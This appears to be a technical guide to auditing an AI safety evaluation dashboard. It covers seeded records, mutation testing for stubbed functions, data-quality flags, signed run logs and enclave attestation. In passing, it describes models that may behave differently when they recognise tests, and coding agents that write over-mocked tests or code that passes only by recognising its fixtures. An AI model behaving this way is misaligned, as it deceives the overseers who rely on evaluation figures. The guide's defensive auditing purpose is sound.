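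Seeded records are better if they are hard to recognize. The auditor can copy real harmful records under ordinary-looking IDs, spread them over the day, choose their number at random and keep the date secret. This conflicts with NIST's advice to mark every test record, because a visible code that makes the records easy to remove also makes them easy to detect. Marked records are the sensible choice if the main worry is accidental error, but if the auditor suspects fabrication, only the auditor should hold the list of IDs, and the company has to accept a brief distortion of its figures. The auditor should also recompute the rate for ordinary days picked afterwards, since nobody could have known which days to prepare.

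The model behind the dashboard may also behave differently during tests. This doesn't affect seeded records, because their answers already exist, but a live and correctly calculated 2.0% could still understate how often the model complies with harmful requests from real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study didn't measure whether models act differently when they recognize an evaluation.

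Developers look for signs of this by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new language model and cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out what makes a test recognizable. The institute took tasks from its staff's use of a coding agent and reran them in its evaluation software, which separates the effect of the task from that of the test environment.

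## Checking whether the software tests would notice a stub

Tests on the running system show how the dashboard behaves today. Most development teams also keep software tests, small programs that call parts of the code and check the results, and usually run them after each code change. If someone replaces the tile's rate function with `return 0.02` next month, these tests may be the first chance to catch it. An auditor who hears that all the tests pass should ask whether any would fail if the function were a stub.

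### Why passing tests prove little

Teams often judge their tests by code coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. A line counts as covered even if no test checks what it did. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a small program that keeps a total, starting at 0. Its only test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test runs every line, so coverage is 100%. But if the function that adds numbers were empty, the total would stay at 0, which is also even, and the test would still pass.

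A test of the tile's rate function can have the same weakness.

```
test rate_is_valid:
    rate = harmful_rate(load("fixture.json"))
    assert rate >= 0 and rate <= 1
```

The last line is an assertion, the part of a test that checks a result. This one accepts any number from 0 to 1, so a stub containing only `return 0.02` passes. Some tests have no assertion and fail only if the program crashes, and a function that returns a constant is unlikely to crash it.

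### Turning functions into stubs on purpose

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures how well tests find faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they would have missed that fault. Niedermayr and colleagues introduced an extreme version, which in effect turns each function into a stub by removing its whole body and, if it has to return something, putting in a fixed value. A function is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but all still pass whichever stub replaces it.

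Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, give the procedure as an algorithm ("method" is the Java term for a function that belongs to a class). In simplified form:

```
for each function that the tests run, except trivial ones:
    make one variant for each replacement value
    for each variant:
        put it into the original program
        run the tests
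    if no test failed for any variant:
        mark the function as pseudo-tested
```

The replacement values depend on what the function returns.

| The function returns | Replacements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An empty body |
| True or false | `true`, `false` |
| A whole number | `0`, `1` |
| A decimal number | `0.0`, `0.1` |
| A single character | A space, `A` |
| Text | Empty text, `"A"` |
| An array (a list of values) | An empty array |
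| Any other object | `null`, meaning no object |

*Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024) explains that most simple types get two values because a single one might happen to be what the tests expect. The tile's rate is a decimal number, so the tool would try 0.0 and 0.1. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the test above would pass each time, and the tool would mark the rate function as pseudo-tested.

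These standard values can miss the stub that matters most here. Suppose a better test uses a fixture (a stored set of test data) of 50 records, one of them harmful, and asserts that the rate is exactly 0.02. The test fails for 0.0 and 0.1, so the tool reports no problem, but `return 0.02` would pass. The auditor should therefore add the displayed figure and any default found in the code to the replacement values.

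The auditor should also read the list of functions the tool skipped. Vera-Pérez and colleagues leave out functions that already return a constant, since replacing one constant with another may change nothing. If the rate function is already a stub, their procedure would skip it.

Sometimes the tests catch one replacement but not the other. If the only fixture contains no harmful records, for example, the expected rate is 0, so `return 0.0` passes and `return 0.1` fails. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) calls such a function partially tested. Vera-Pérez and colleagues would not count it as pseudo-tested, because they require the tests to pass with every replacement. On a safety dashboard it deserves the same attention as a pseudo-tested function, because zero is a likely default.

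### Why two fixtures defeat every constant

The remedy is a second fixture with a different expected rate. Suppose it has 40 records, of which 8 are harmful, 24 are harmless and 8 are failed attempts. The tile divides by all attempts, so the expected rate is 8 / 40 = 0.20.

| Test | `return 0.0` | `return 0.1` | `return 0.02` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is between 0 and 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
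| The first fixture gives 0.02 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The first gives 0.02 and the second gives 0.20 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No other constant can pass the last test either, because the function must return 0.02 for the first fixture and 0.20 for the second.

Tests of decimal numbers often allow a small error t, so the two expected rates, a and b, have to differ by more than 2t. Otherwise, a constant could be within t of both and pass both tests. With rates of 2% and 3% and a tolerance of one percentage point, a constant 2.5% would pass. With rates of 2% and 20%, no constant could pass both tests unless the tolerance were at least nine points.

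Other differences between the fixtures also help. If both had 50 records, a function that counted the harmful answers and always divided by 50 would pass. With 40 records in the second fixture, that function returns 0.16 and fails. Including failed attempts tests the formula, because a program that left them out would return 8 / 32 = 0.25.

A function could still pass tests on two fixtures by recognizing them. A developer or coding agent who wanted only to make the tests pass could have it return 0.02 for 50 records and 0.20 for anything else. An auditor who suspects this can run the function on new fixtures that the developers haven't seen.

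### How common pseudo-tested functions are

Niedermayr and colleagues found pseudo-tested functions in all 14 open-source Java projects they analyzed. On average, 11.41% of the functions they altered were pseudo-tested in the six projects with unit tests, and 35.48% in the eight with system tests, which run the whole program and check the end result. A test that opens the dashboard and checks that the page loads is a system test, so it may run the rate function without checking the rate.

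Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated the study with a new tool and 21 Java projects, 19 of which were not in the original sample. Of the 28,808 functions they analyzed, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. In the project with the highest share, most of the pseudo-tested functions wrote descriptive data into medical images, and the tests never checked those data.

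Dashboard tests could easily repeat some of these weaknesses. One test sent data to two outputs and checked that they matched. With the writing function emptied, both outputs were blank, so the test still passed. A test that checks whether a dashboard tile matches the server's response would have the same flaw, because a stub on the server would feed both. Another test called a comparison function many times without checking any result. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that one of the test's inputs was wrong.

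Betka and Wagner tried the method on commercial software from the semiconductor industry with 11,424 unit tests and found that 291 of 2,041 functions, or 14%, were pseudo-tested. Counting the lines in those functions as uncovered would lower the project's coverage from 89% to 82%. They examined 25 of these functions. Eight had tests without assertions, three had tests that missed some property, and the other 14 did side tasks, such as logging, that the tests weren't meant to check. Betka and Wagner also cite a median of 10.1% across 19 open-source projects from Niedermayr's 2019 dissertation.

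None of these samples is known to include an evaluation dashboard, so the figures are a reason to run the check, not an estimate of what it will find. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that functions returning nothing, or only true or false, were pseudo-tested more often than others. The function that calculates the rate may therefore be less likely to be pseudo-tested than one that saves each grade to the database and returns nothing.

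### Mocks in tests written by coding agents

Tests also replace parts of the program with simulated components, called mocks, so that the tests can run without a live database or paid model calls. A mock in the wrong place can hide a stub.

```
test tile_shows_rate:
    mock harmful_rate so that it returns 0.02
    assert tile.text == "2.0%"
```

A test that mocks the rate function is a reasonable check of how the page formats a number, but it never runs the real function. If no other test does, extreme mutation will skip the function, because it alters only code that the tests run. It's better to mock the database so that it returns the two fixtures, and the real calculation runs on records with a known answer.

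Coding agents add mocks somewhat more often than other contributors do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of code changes) that developers and agents made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of the others (40,966 of 158,326).

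Part of that gap may come from differences between projects. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors in the same project, the difference was small where agents were very active and negligible where they were less active. They identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code and didn't measure whether the mocks made tests miss more faults. They advise putting rules about mocks in the instruction files that agents read. One project's file bans all mocks except for the language model. That rule would also suit an evaluation harness, since model calls cost money and the answers vary. Agents made five commits that added mocks in that project, and two appeared to break the rule.

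Mocks can also make a test stronger if the test checks how the program used them. Suppose a mocked database returns the same records for every query. The test will pass even if the program omits the "last 24 hours" filter, unless an assertion checks that the query included it. The same assertion would also fail for a function that returns 0.02 without querying the database.

Coding agents often leave out assertions about how a program used its mocks. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the mocks, their prepared answers and these assertions from 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, then asked six language models and three coding agents to write the missing parts. The agents' tests nearly always passed, but on average they reproduced only 53% of the original assertions about mocks in Java and 42% in Python.

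An agent that ran out of time before any version of its tests had passed delivered nothing, which probably lowered those averages. But time doesn't explain most of the gap. One agent, mini-SWE-agent, delivered passing tests for about 96% of the Python tasks and still reproduced only 37% of the assertions. A passing set of agent-written tests can therefore lack many of the checks in its reference version, although the agent may have written different assertions that work as well. The study left the assertions about the program's results in place, so it doesn't show how often agents omit those.

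### Cost, false alarms and the live server

Extreme mutation takes time because the tool has to rerun tests for every replacement. The 11,424 tests in Betka and Wagner's study normally took 12 seconds, and extreme mutation took 13 minutes. Traditional mutation testing took 37 minutes with a standard set of changes and just over four hours with the full set. An auditor only needs to alter the few functions between the database and the tile. Five functions with three replacement values each would take 15 runs, or three minutes at 12 seconds a run.

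Reviewing the results takes longer. Some replacements are equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, so no test could detect them. No general method can identify all of these, so a person has to check the doubtful cases. Many real gaps in the tests don't matter much. The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested functions with Vera-Pérez and colleagues and thought only 30 deserved more testing. They usually dismissed debugging aids and trivial code but wanted better tests for core functions, which would include the rate function on a safety dashboard.

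A function can pass the check and still contain lines that could be deleted without any test failing. Maton and colleagues deleted individual statements as well as whole function bodies in 27 Java projects. They found 722 statements that the tests ran but whose deletion no test detected, and 48% of these were in functions that had passed extreme mutation. On the dashboard, such a statement might be the line that removes debugging runs before the program calculates the rate. If neither fixture contains a debugging run, the tests will pass without that line.

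*Mind the Gap* (2023) similarly concludes that extreme mutation is most useful early on, when whole functions lack effective tests, and may help little with subtler gaps. Most of this research concerns Java, but Bekele's *PyPseudo* (2025) brought both kinds of deletion to Python. Fallback code needs a separate test in which the query fails.

Even excellent tests can't show that the live server uses the tested code, because the server may be running an older version or have demonstration mode on. The auditor should ask for the test results for the exact version that the live server reports, and should still test the tile with seeded records.

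## Showing the source, age and status of each value

Most dashboard readers don't have the access needed to trace a figure, seed records or check the software tests. They see only a number and a label. The page can give them some evidence that the values are live if it also shows where each figure came from, how old it is and what is missing from it.

### A light that showed only the command

On March 28, 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. The plant had installed a control room light for this valve after it stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

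Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, lists the lack of an indicator for the valve's actual position among several root causes of the accident, along with poorly prioritized alarms and inadequate training. Marsh writes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for that position.

Status lines on an evaluation dashboard can look normal after the harness has stopped producing records. "Updated 09:12" may give the time the browser last requested data, and "daily run started" may mean only that a scheduler issued a command.

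After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an action plan. NRC's *Task II.D* called for design changes to provide "positive indication of valve position", and one item required plant control rooms to show the position of relief and safety valves. NRC's *References and Guidance* lists a paragraph of the federal regulations on "direct indication" of the same valves.

*Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests of sensors that give a direct indication of whether a valve is open by picking up the noise of steam flowing through it. On six common types of valve, the sound level was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. The sensors respond to the steam, whatever signal the control system has sent. The equivalent for a dashboard is to take the age and counts on the tile from the run records, not from the scheduler or the page.

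### Quality flags in the power grid

Electrical substations constantly send readings to control centers, and some of those readings are old or faulty. IEC 61850, a communication standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), attaches quality flags to the values. IEC's *Communication networks and systems in substations* (2003) defines three levels of validity. A value is "good" if the system has detected nothing abnormal, and "invalid" if the receiver should not use it. It is "questionable" if something looks abnormal but the value could still be right, so the receiver decides whether to use it. Other flags give the reason for the rating or describe the value's origin.

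| Flag | Meaning in a substation | Equivalent on the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A supervision function has detected a fault | The database query failed |
| Old data | No update arrived within a set time | The newest answer is older than the label allows |
| Test | The value is a test value | The figure includes seeded records |
| Operator blocked | An operator has frozen the value | Someone has paused the tile's updates |
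| Source | "Process" if the value came from the equipment, "substituted" if something replaced it | The program computed the rate from run records, or filled it in |

The test flag is independent of the other flags, so a value can be marked both "test" and "good". This suits seeded records, which should look normal apart from the test flag.

Two values for the source may not be enough. The Common Information Model (CIM), a related data model for grid software, has a third, "defaulted". *Quality61850*, a page from Netbeheer Nederland, the Dutch association of grid operators, describes a value as "acquired from the process, defaulted or substituted". Berry pointed out in *Quality61850 Class does not match the definition of Quality in IEC 61850-7-2* that IEC 61850 has no "defaulted". The CIM working group kept the extra value and noted the difference. The distinction is useful on a dashboard,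 where "substituted" could mean yesterday's rate, which was at least measured, and "defaulted" could mean a constant such as 0.02.

Nuclear guidance uses different categories. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) recommends that operators be able to tell whether a user entered a value, a sensor measured it, or a program calculated it from other measurements. A dashboard also needs the user-entered category, because a hardcoded 2.0% belongs there.

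How useful an old value is depends on what it describes. Under IEC 61850, a failure makes a value invalid, but age makes it only questionable. Berry gives the example of an old switch position, which software may still use to work out how the grid is connected. A switch can stay in one position for months, but a harmful-compliance rate can change as soon as the company updates its model, which makes a rate measured before the update much less useful.

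### A record for each figure

A dashboard can apply the same idea by storing a small record with every figure. For the running example, it would look like this:

```
value           2.5%
numerator       20 harmful answers
denominator     800 graded answers
failed          200 attempts
newest answer   December 4, 2026, 08:41 UTC
code version    7f3a91c
source          computed from run records
status          partial
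```

Showing the numerator and denominator lets a reader recompute the rate and see that it leaves out failed attempts. The code version should come from the running server. The timestamp should show when the model wrote its newest answer, not when the harness saved the record. Otherwise, a six-day-old cached answer would look new.

The tile has room for only part of this. It could show the rate, the two counts, the time and any warning, with the rest one click away. The NRC recommends a similar arrangement for control rooms, where the main display shows each value's quality and a separate page gives the individual sensor readings. It also mentions an onscreen clock as a way to show that a display is working, but the clock would keep running even if the rate hadn't changed for a week.

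### When to show "no data", "stale" or "partial"

The tile should read "no data" when the query fails or returns no graded answers, or when the attempts don't add up to the planned total. The value field then stays empty instead of showing zero.

The tile should read "stale" when the newest answer behind its figure is past a set age limit. A working query for the last 24 hours can't return a stale figure. If the harness stops, the query will come back empty within a day, and the tile should read "no data". Stale figures come from caches and saved results, so the program has to check the age each time it displays a figure. If it checks only when it saves the figure, the tile will keep showing the old rate as "current".

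The age limit should be based on the run schedule. Suppose a daily run lasts from 06:00 to 08:00 and the page publishes the result at 08:00. Just before the next result appears, the newest answer is almost 24 hours old. A 24-hour limit would raise a warning whenever a run finished a few minutes late. A 26-hour limit allows for a two-hour delay, but the label should then read "latest daily run" instead of "last 24 hours".

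"Partial" is the hardest status to define. A few attempts will probably fail on most days, and if every failure triggered the warning, people would stop noticing it. One solution is to show "partial" only when the missing results could change a decision. Suppose the company blocks the release of any model with a rate above 3%. With 200 failed attempts, the rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2.0% to 22.0%, so the tile needs the warning. After the reruns described earlier, ten results are missing and the range is 2.5% to 3.5%. That still includes 3%, so the warning stays. If six of those ten then came back harmless, the range would narrow to 2.5% to 2.9%, and the warning could be removed. The tile should always show the number of failed attempts.

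```
if query_failed or graded == 0 or graded + failed + excluded != planned:
    value = empty
    warnings = ["no data"]
else:
    if now - newest_answer > age_limit:     add "stale" to warnings
    if lowest_rate <= 3% < highest_rate:    add "partial" to warnings
```

If a figure is both stale and partial, the tile should show both warnings. If the page also shows the last good rate, that rate needs its own record, such as "No data. Last figure 2.5%, December 4, stale."

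### How existing tools show a gap

Industrial monitoring software often makes missing data obvious. According to AVEVA's *Data Quality*, charts in Plant SCADA, the company's program for monitoring and controlling industrial plants, show a solid line for good samples and, by default, no line where a sample is missing or invalid. Generac's *Entity Tag Values and Data Quality* describes live views that show "???" instead of a number when a reading is bad or unavailable. They also show "???" when a formula refers to invalid data, so a calculation can't turn a bad input into a normal-looking result.

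Other designs can hide missing data. According to its documentation, another AVEVA product ranks eleven data statuses and gives each its own color. When a record has two statuses, the screen shows the color of the higher one. "Valid" ranks above "No Data", so a record that is partly valid and partly empty looks valid. On a dashboard with this ranking, an evaluation with 800 graded answers and 200 missing ones would look valid.

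Some settings replace a missing value with a number. The clause Grafana suggests for queries without data returns 0. *Quality Attribute*, a page from the manual for Siemens' SIPROTEC 5 grid-protection devices, describes a setting for on/off signals whose source has gone into a test state. By default, the device keeps using the last valid value, but it can be set to use 0 or 1 instead.

These choices are reasonable for a device that must keep working and needs some input to do so, but a dashboard tile has no such need. A value of 1 would appear there as 100% harmful, which would at least make someone investigate.

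### Carrying the flags through an average

Most dashboards combine figures, which can hide a warning on one input. Suppose the company's 1,000 prompts fall into four categories of 250. This time every attempt gets a grade, but the query for weapons prompts fails and the program fills in zero.

| Category | Harmful answers in the records | Harmful answers the program used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
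| Weapons | 20 | 0 | Defaulted |
| Hacking | 4 | 4 | Computed |
| Fraud | 6 | 6 | Computed |
| Drugs | 10 | 10 | Computed |
| All 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 20 (2.0%) | ? |

Even bug-free code could label the 2.0% total "computed", because the program did compute it, and readers would not know that a quarter of the input was made up. NRC warns that averaging can mask a failed sensor in the same way, and recommends checks that keep the failed sensor's reading out of an average with valid ones. Here, the dashboard could leave out the weapons prompts and show 20 / 750, or 2.7%, with a warning that one category is missing.

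Sometimes a system can't leave out a missing input. LF Energy's *source*, a page from an open-source energy project, gives the example of an interlock, a safeguard that checks the positions of other switches before allowing a switch to move. If one position doesn't arrive, the system has to substitute a value, and the source flag lets it show that the interlock's result depends on that substitute.

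Experts on the standard have disagreed about how much of this information to pass on. IEC's technical report on applying IEC 61850 has a clause headed "detailQual is not propagated", meaning that a calculated value doesn't inherit the detailed reasons attached to its inputs, such as "old data". Under the report, whether the source is passed on is configurable. The rule about detailed reasons came from a couple of use cases, according to *Propagation of detailQual*, an entry in the issue tracker of UCAIug, a users' group for the standard. Another committee then raised the case of phasors, which describe the size and timing of an alternating current. Devices calculate a phasor from many sampled values, and whoever receives it needs to know the quality of those samples. In October 2023, the working group changed the wording to "typically not propagated" for both the detailed reasons and the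 source.

There is a good argument for dropping the details. If an overall figure combines 30 inputs and each has a warning on 2% of days, independently of the others, the figure would carry a warning on about 45% of days, and people would soon ignore the warnings. An interlock also has to produce a yes or no, and the reason a reading is old matters mainly to whoever fixes the fault.

An average on a safety dashboard is closer to the phasor, because its meaning depends on the quality of all its inputs. It should therefore keep the source and say how much of the figure is affected, which is more informative than a single warning:

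```
value           2.0%
source          computed for 750 attempts, defaulted for 250
newest answer   08:41 UTC (oldest category: 08:12 UTC)
```

If the program calculated the age from only the newest time in the four categories, one fresh category could hide three that stopped updating last week. The program can add up the counts of graded and failed attempts across the categories and put the reasons for each warning on the detail page.

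Flags can also disappear when a figure moves between systems. *EN 62361-2:2013*, a standard on quality codes in the power industry, documents where translation between protocols may lose quality information, according to its iTeh Standards catalog entry. The CIM status "defaulted", for example, has no exact equivalent in IEC 61850 and would have to become "substituted" or, misleadingly, "process". Dashboard figures can lose their flags more simply, when someone exports the rates to a spreadsheet that has no column for the flag or copies only "2.0%" into a slide.

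### A label depends on the code that sets it

A stub can return a complete and false record as easily as it returns a false number.

```
return { value: 0.02, numerator: 20, denominator: 1000,
         source: "computed from run records", status: "current" }
```

A label can also be unintentionally false, because it may have its own default. Under IEC (2020), a device that doesn't support a flag uses the flag's default value. The default source is "process", and the defaults for "old data" and "test" are false. A device that never checks the age of its data can therefore send the same flags as one that checked and found the data fresh. A dashboard should start every record with the source "unknown" and change it to "computed" only in the code that has just read the run records.

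The people who maintain labels can also mix them up. When the CIM working group revised its flags, the release notes in Berry's entry swapped the descriptions of the flags for suspicious and replaced values. The mistake may be confined to the notes, but a programmer who followed them would mislabel values.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants had a larger version of this problem with screens that summarize a plant's safety status. In 1985, the regulator decided to survey six plants. NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports that five had declared their screens operational, as their licenses or orders required, but the screens at two of those five were not operational. Half of the six plants had invalid data or alarms that could mislead users, in most cases because nobody had updated the software to match changes in the plant. Some operators said they wouldn't use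 the screens under any circumstances. The survey is small and 40 years old, but it shows that a formal declaration of "operational" can be wrong even under a strict regulator.

Errors in the record are still easier to catch than errors in a bare percentage, because an auditor can compare its counts, times and code version with the database and the server. When the auditor disconnects the database, as described earlier, the status should change along with the number. If the rate disappears but the line below it still reads "computed, current", the status label is hardcoded.

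## Signed and tamper-evident records of evaluation runs

An auditor who compares a tile's record with the database assumes the database still holds what the harness originally wrote. Someone with enough access could change the run records, the summary and the tile together so that all three still match. Tamper-evident records let an outsider detect such an edit afterwards, though they can't prevent it.

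### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the company gives an auditor the hash of its test set today, the auditor can check next month that the file is the same without having kept a copy.

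A hash stored in the same database as the file gives no protection, because anyone who edits the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that hash. An editor without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the changed file.

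Programs link the 1,000 run records in a hash chain because signing each record separately would not reveal a missing one. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives the formula for the links. The signature on the last link follows a similar design by Keita and Homan.

```
link[0]   = a string of zeros
link[j]   = hash(link[j-1] + record[j])        # for j = 1 to 1,000
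signature = sign(link[1000], private key)
```

Each link depends on its own record and every earlier one, so the last link is a fingerprint of all the run's records and their order. Kao proves that two different logs can end in the same link only if someone has found two inputs with the same hash.

The company could still discard the whole chain and start another. An append-only log guards against this because outsiders keep copies of its latest hash and can use them to detect any later version that removes or changes earlier entries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends a log built on a Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash remains. For 1,000 records this takes ten rounds of pairing, so the company can prove that one record belongs to the log by supplying ten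 other hashes, without showing the other 999 records.

### Changing one stored grade

Suppose someone changes record 417 from "harmful" to "harmless" after the run, which lowers the rate from 2.0% to 1.9%. The hashes below are shortened and invented.

```
                 original log     edited log
link 416         5d0e...          5d0e...
record 417       harmful          harmless
link 417         a41c...          77f9...
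link 418         c2b6...          0e3d...
...
link 1,000       91fa...          d860...
signature        fits 91fa...     does not fit d860...
```

If the editor changes only the grade, a verifier who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at record 417. If the editor also recalculates all 584 links from there to the end, the log will be internally consistent, but its final link will no longer match the signature.

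Keita and Homan write that verification also locates the altered entry, which is true if the editor left the later links unchanged. If the editor recomputed them, the verifier can tell only that something changed, unless somebody kept the original links. Signing every hundredth link as well would narrow the search to a block of 100 records, such as 401 to 500.

A reviewer with a good reason to correct the grade in record 417 shouldn't edit that record. The program should add record 1,001, which states the old grade, the new grade, the reviewer and the reason, and then have the new final link signed. The rate can use the corrected grade while the log keeps both grades.

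### Tying the tile to its run

The chain protects the grades but not the figure on the page. To protect that as well, the program can put the figure and the hashes of everything behind it into one record and have the whole record signed:

```
displayed     2.0% (20 / 1,000), "last 24 hours"
code          hash of the harness, grader and rate calculation
settings      hash of the live server's settings
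model         hash of the model's weights
test set      hash of the 1,000 prompts
run records   final link of the chain
time          December 4, 2026, 09:00 UTC, from an outside timestamp service
signature     covers every line above
```

A single signature covers all the lines because, with separate signatures, someone could pair last week's result with this week's model and each part would still pass verification.

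Bicakci describes a similar bundle for grant applications that a language model helps to score, with a list of checks for whoever receives it. Adapted to the tile, the checks are:

1. Confirm that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
2. Compare the hashes of the code, settings, model and test set with a list of approved versions.
3. Recalculate the chain from the 1,000 run records and compare its last link.
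4. Recompute the rate from those records.
5. Compare the result with what the page shows, and the times in the records with the label.

The company should state the gaps in the bundle. A company that tests another firm's model can't hash the weights, so it can record only the version name the provider returns. The timestamp shows only that the record existed by 09:00, so a newly signed record can still be based on old cached answers.

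### Keita and Homan's requirements

A signature is worth little if the person reporting the result can sign anything. Keita and Homan used two invented tables to show that a result's plausibility doesn't prove that it is real. They use the term "experiment nonrepudiation" for the property that is missing, in which a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to a particular run and the author can't later alter or deny it. They set six requirements for any system that claims to provide this.

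| Requirement | Meaning | For the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity | The observing software doesn't change the computation | Prompts, answers and grades stay as they would have been |
| Data blindness | The observer never accesses the dataset itself | It may note how large the test set is, but not read it |
| Execution-binding | The record links the numbers to the run that produced them, with signs of real computing work | The hardware was active in a way that fits 1,000 attempts |
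| Tamper-evidence | A change to any field invalidates the signature | Nobody can turn 2.5% into 2.0% unnoticed |
| Author-key separation | An independent service holds the signing key | The reporting team can't sign its own figures |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record with a separate tool and a public key | A customer needn't take the company's word |

They also state the goal as a formula, where R is the observer's record of the run, and R\* and s\* are the record and signature that an attacker presents.

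```
Pr[ Verify(R*, s*) = 1  and  R* ≠ R ]  ≤  e_sig + e_hash
```

The left side is the probability that a record passes verification even though it differs from the observer's. It must not exceed the chance of forging a signature (e_sig) plus the chance of finding two records with the same hash (e_hash), both of which are practically zero for the methods used. But the formula takes R as given, so if the observer was fooled during the run, R is false from the start and the condition still holds.

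### K-Veritas and the attacks that remain

Keita and Homan built the K-Veritas tool to show that the requirements can be met. A researcher puts `kveritas run` in front of the usual command. The tool then captures everything the program prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor, memory, GPU and disk activity every second. When the run ends, it reduces the session to one 64-character hash and sends only that hash to a remote service, which signs it with a private key the researcher never holds. The tool's public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote their paper.

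Two of those records show how much the evidence for execution-binding can vary. In one, a test of the small language model Mamba-370M ran for just over five minutes, and GPU use peaked at 97%. In the other, an evaluation lasted 1.8 seconds and left eight readings, with no measurable processor or GPU activity. The second record's signature is valid, but according to the report there was too little activity to judge. A harness that calls a model on another company's servers would probably produce a record more like the second, since it spends most of its time waiting. The provider's usage log would then be better evidence that the calls took place.

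Because the signing service receives only a hash, it can't check what the record contains. The accuracy of the contents depends entirely on the observer, which runs on the author's own machine, and several attacks can bypass it.

K-Veritas counts every run it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, but it can't count runs made elsewhere. A team could try ten versions of the model's instructions on an unobserved machine, pick the one with the lowest harmful-compliance rate, and repeat only that one under observation. Publishing a test plan in advance would make this harder.

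Someone could also write a program that does heavy computation and then prints a chosen number. Keita and Homan reply that such a fake takes most of the work of real research. That is a fair answer for a researcher who wants to avoid running an experiment, but a weaker one for a dashboard. A company that already runs its 1,000 prompts every day can add a line that prints 2.0% at the end with almost no extra work, and the hardware readings will still be genuine. But it can't hide that line from an auditor who reads the sealed source code.

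The observer also relies on the operating system for its readings. An altered operating system, malicious firmware, or a virtual machine that misreports its hardware can supply false ones. Keita and Homan accept that ordinary software can't prevent this, and they name hardware-backed attestation as the next step.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so neither the operating system nor the cloud company that owns the computer can read it. An enclave can also prove to someone far away what software it started:

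1. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that derives from secrets built in at the factory.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the hashes against the approved software, and the number against the one sent.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The hashes are informative only if the auditor knows which code produces them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) therefore calls for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program and hash.

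Enclaves protect against a compromised operating system, but they require trust in the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. Researchers have also broken some enclave designs. The signed report includes the hash of the enclave's base software, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety benchmarks inside an enclave. When it starts, the enclave creates an encryption key, and its signed report shows that the key belongs to the approved software. The developer encrypts the model with that key, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions the same way, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and releases a single result. It then publishes an attestation in a public log that ties the result to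 the hashes of the model, test code and dataset. Users can later check that a live service is running the tested model, because the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match.

The result must be signed too, or someone could replace it. The paper's text includes it among the signed items, but the pseudocode for this step signs only the hashes of the model and the test. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, but a programmer who followed it literally would leave the result unprotected.

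The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model was compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic content.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Toxic answers | Knowledge-test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 2.4% | 51.4% |
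| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 2.0% | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 1.7% | 48.6% |
| GPU, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 2.6% | 58.9% |

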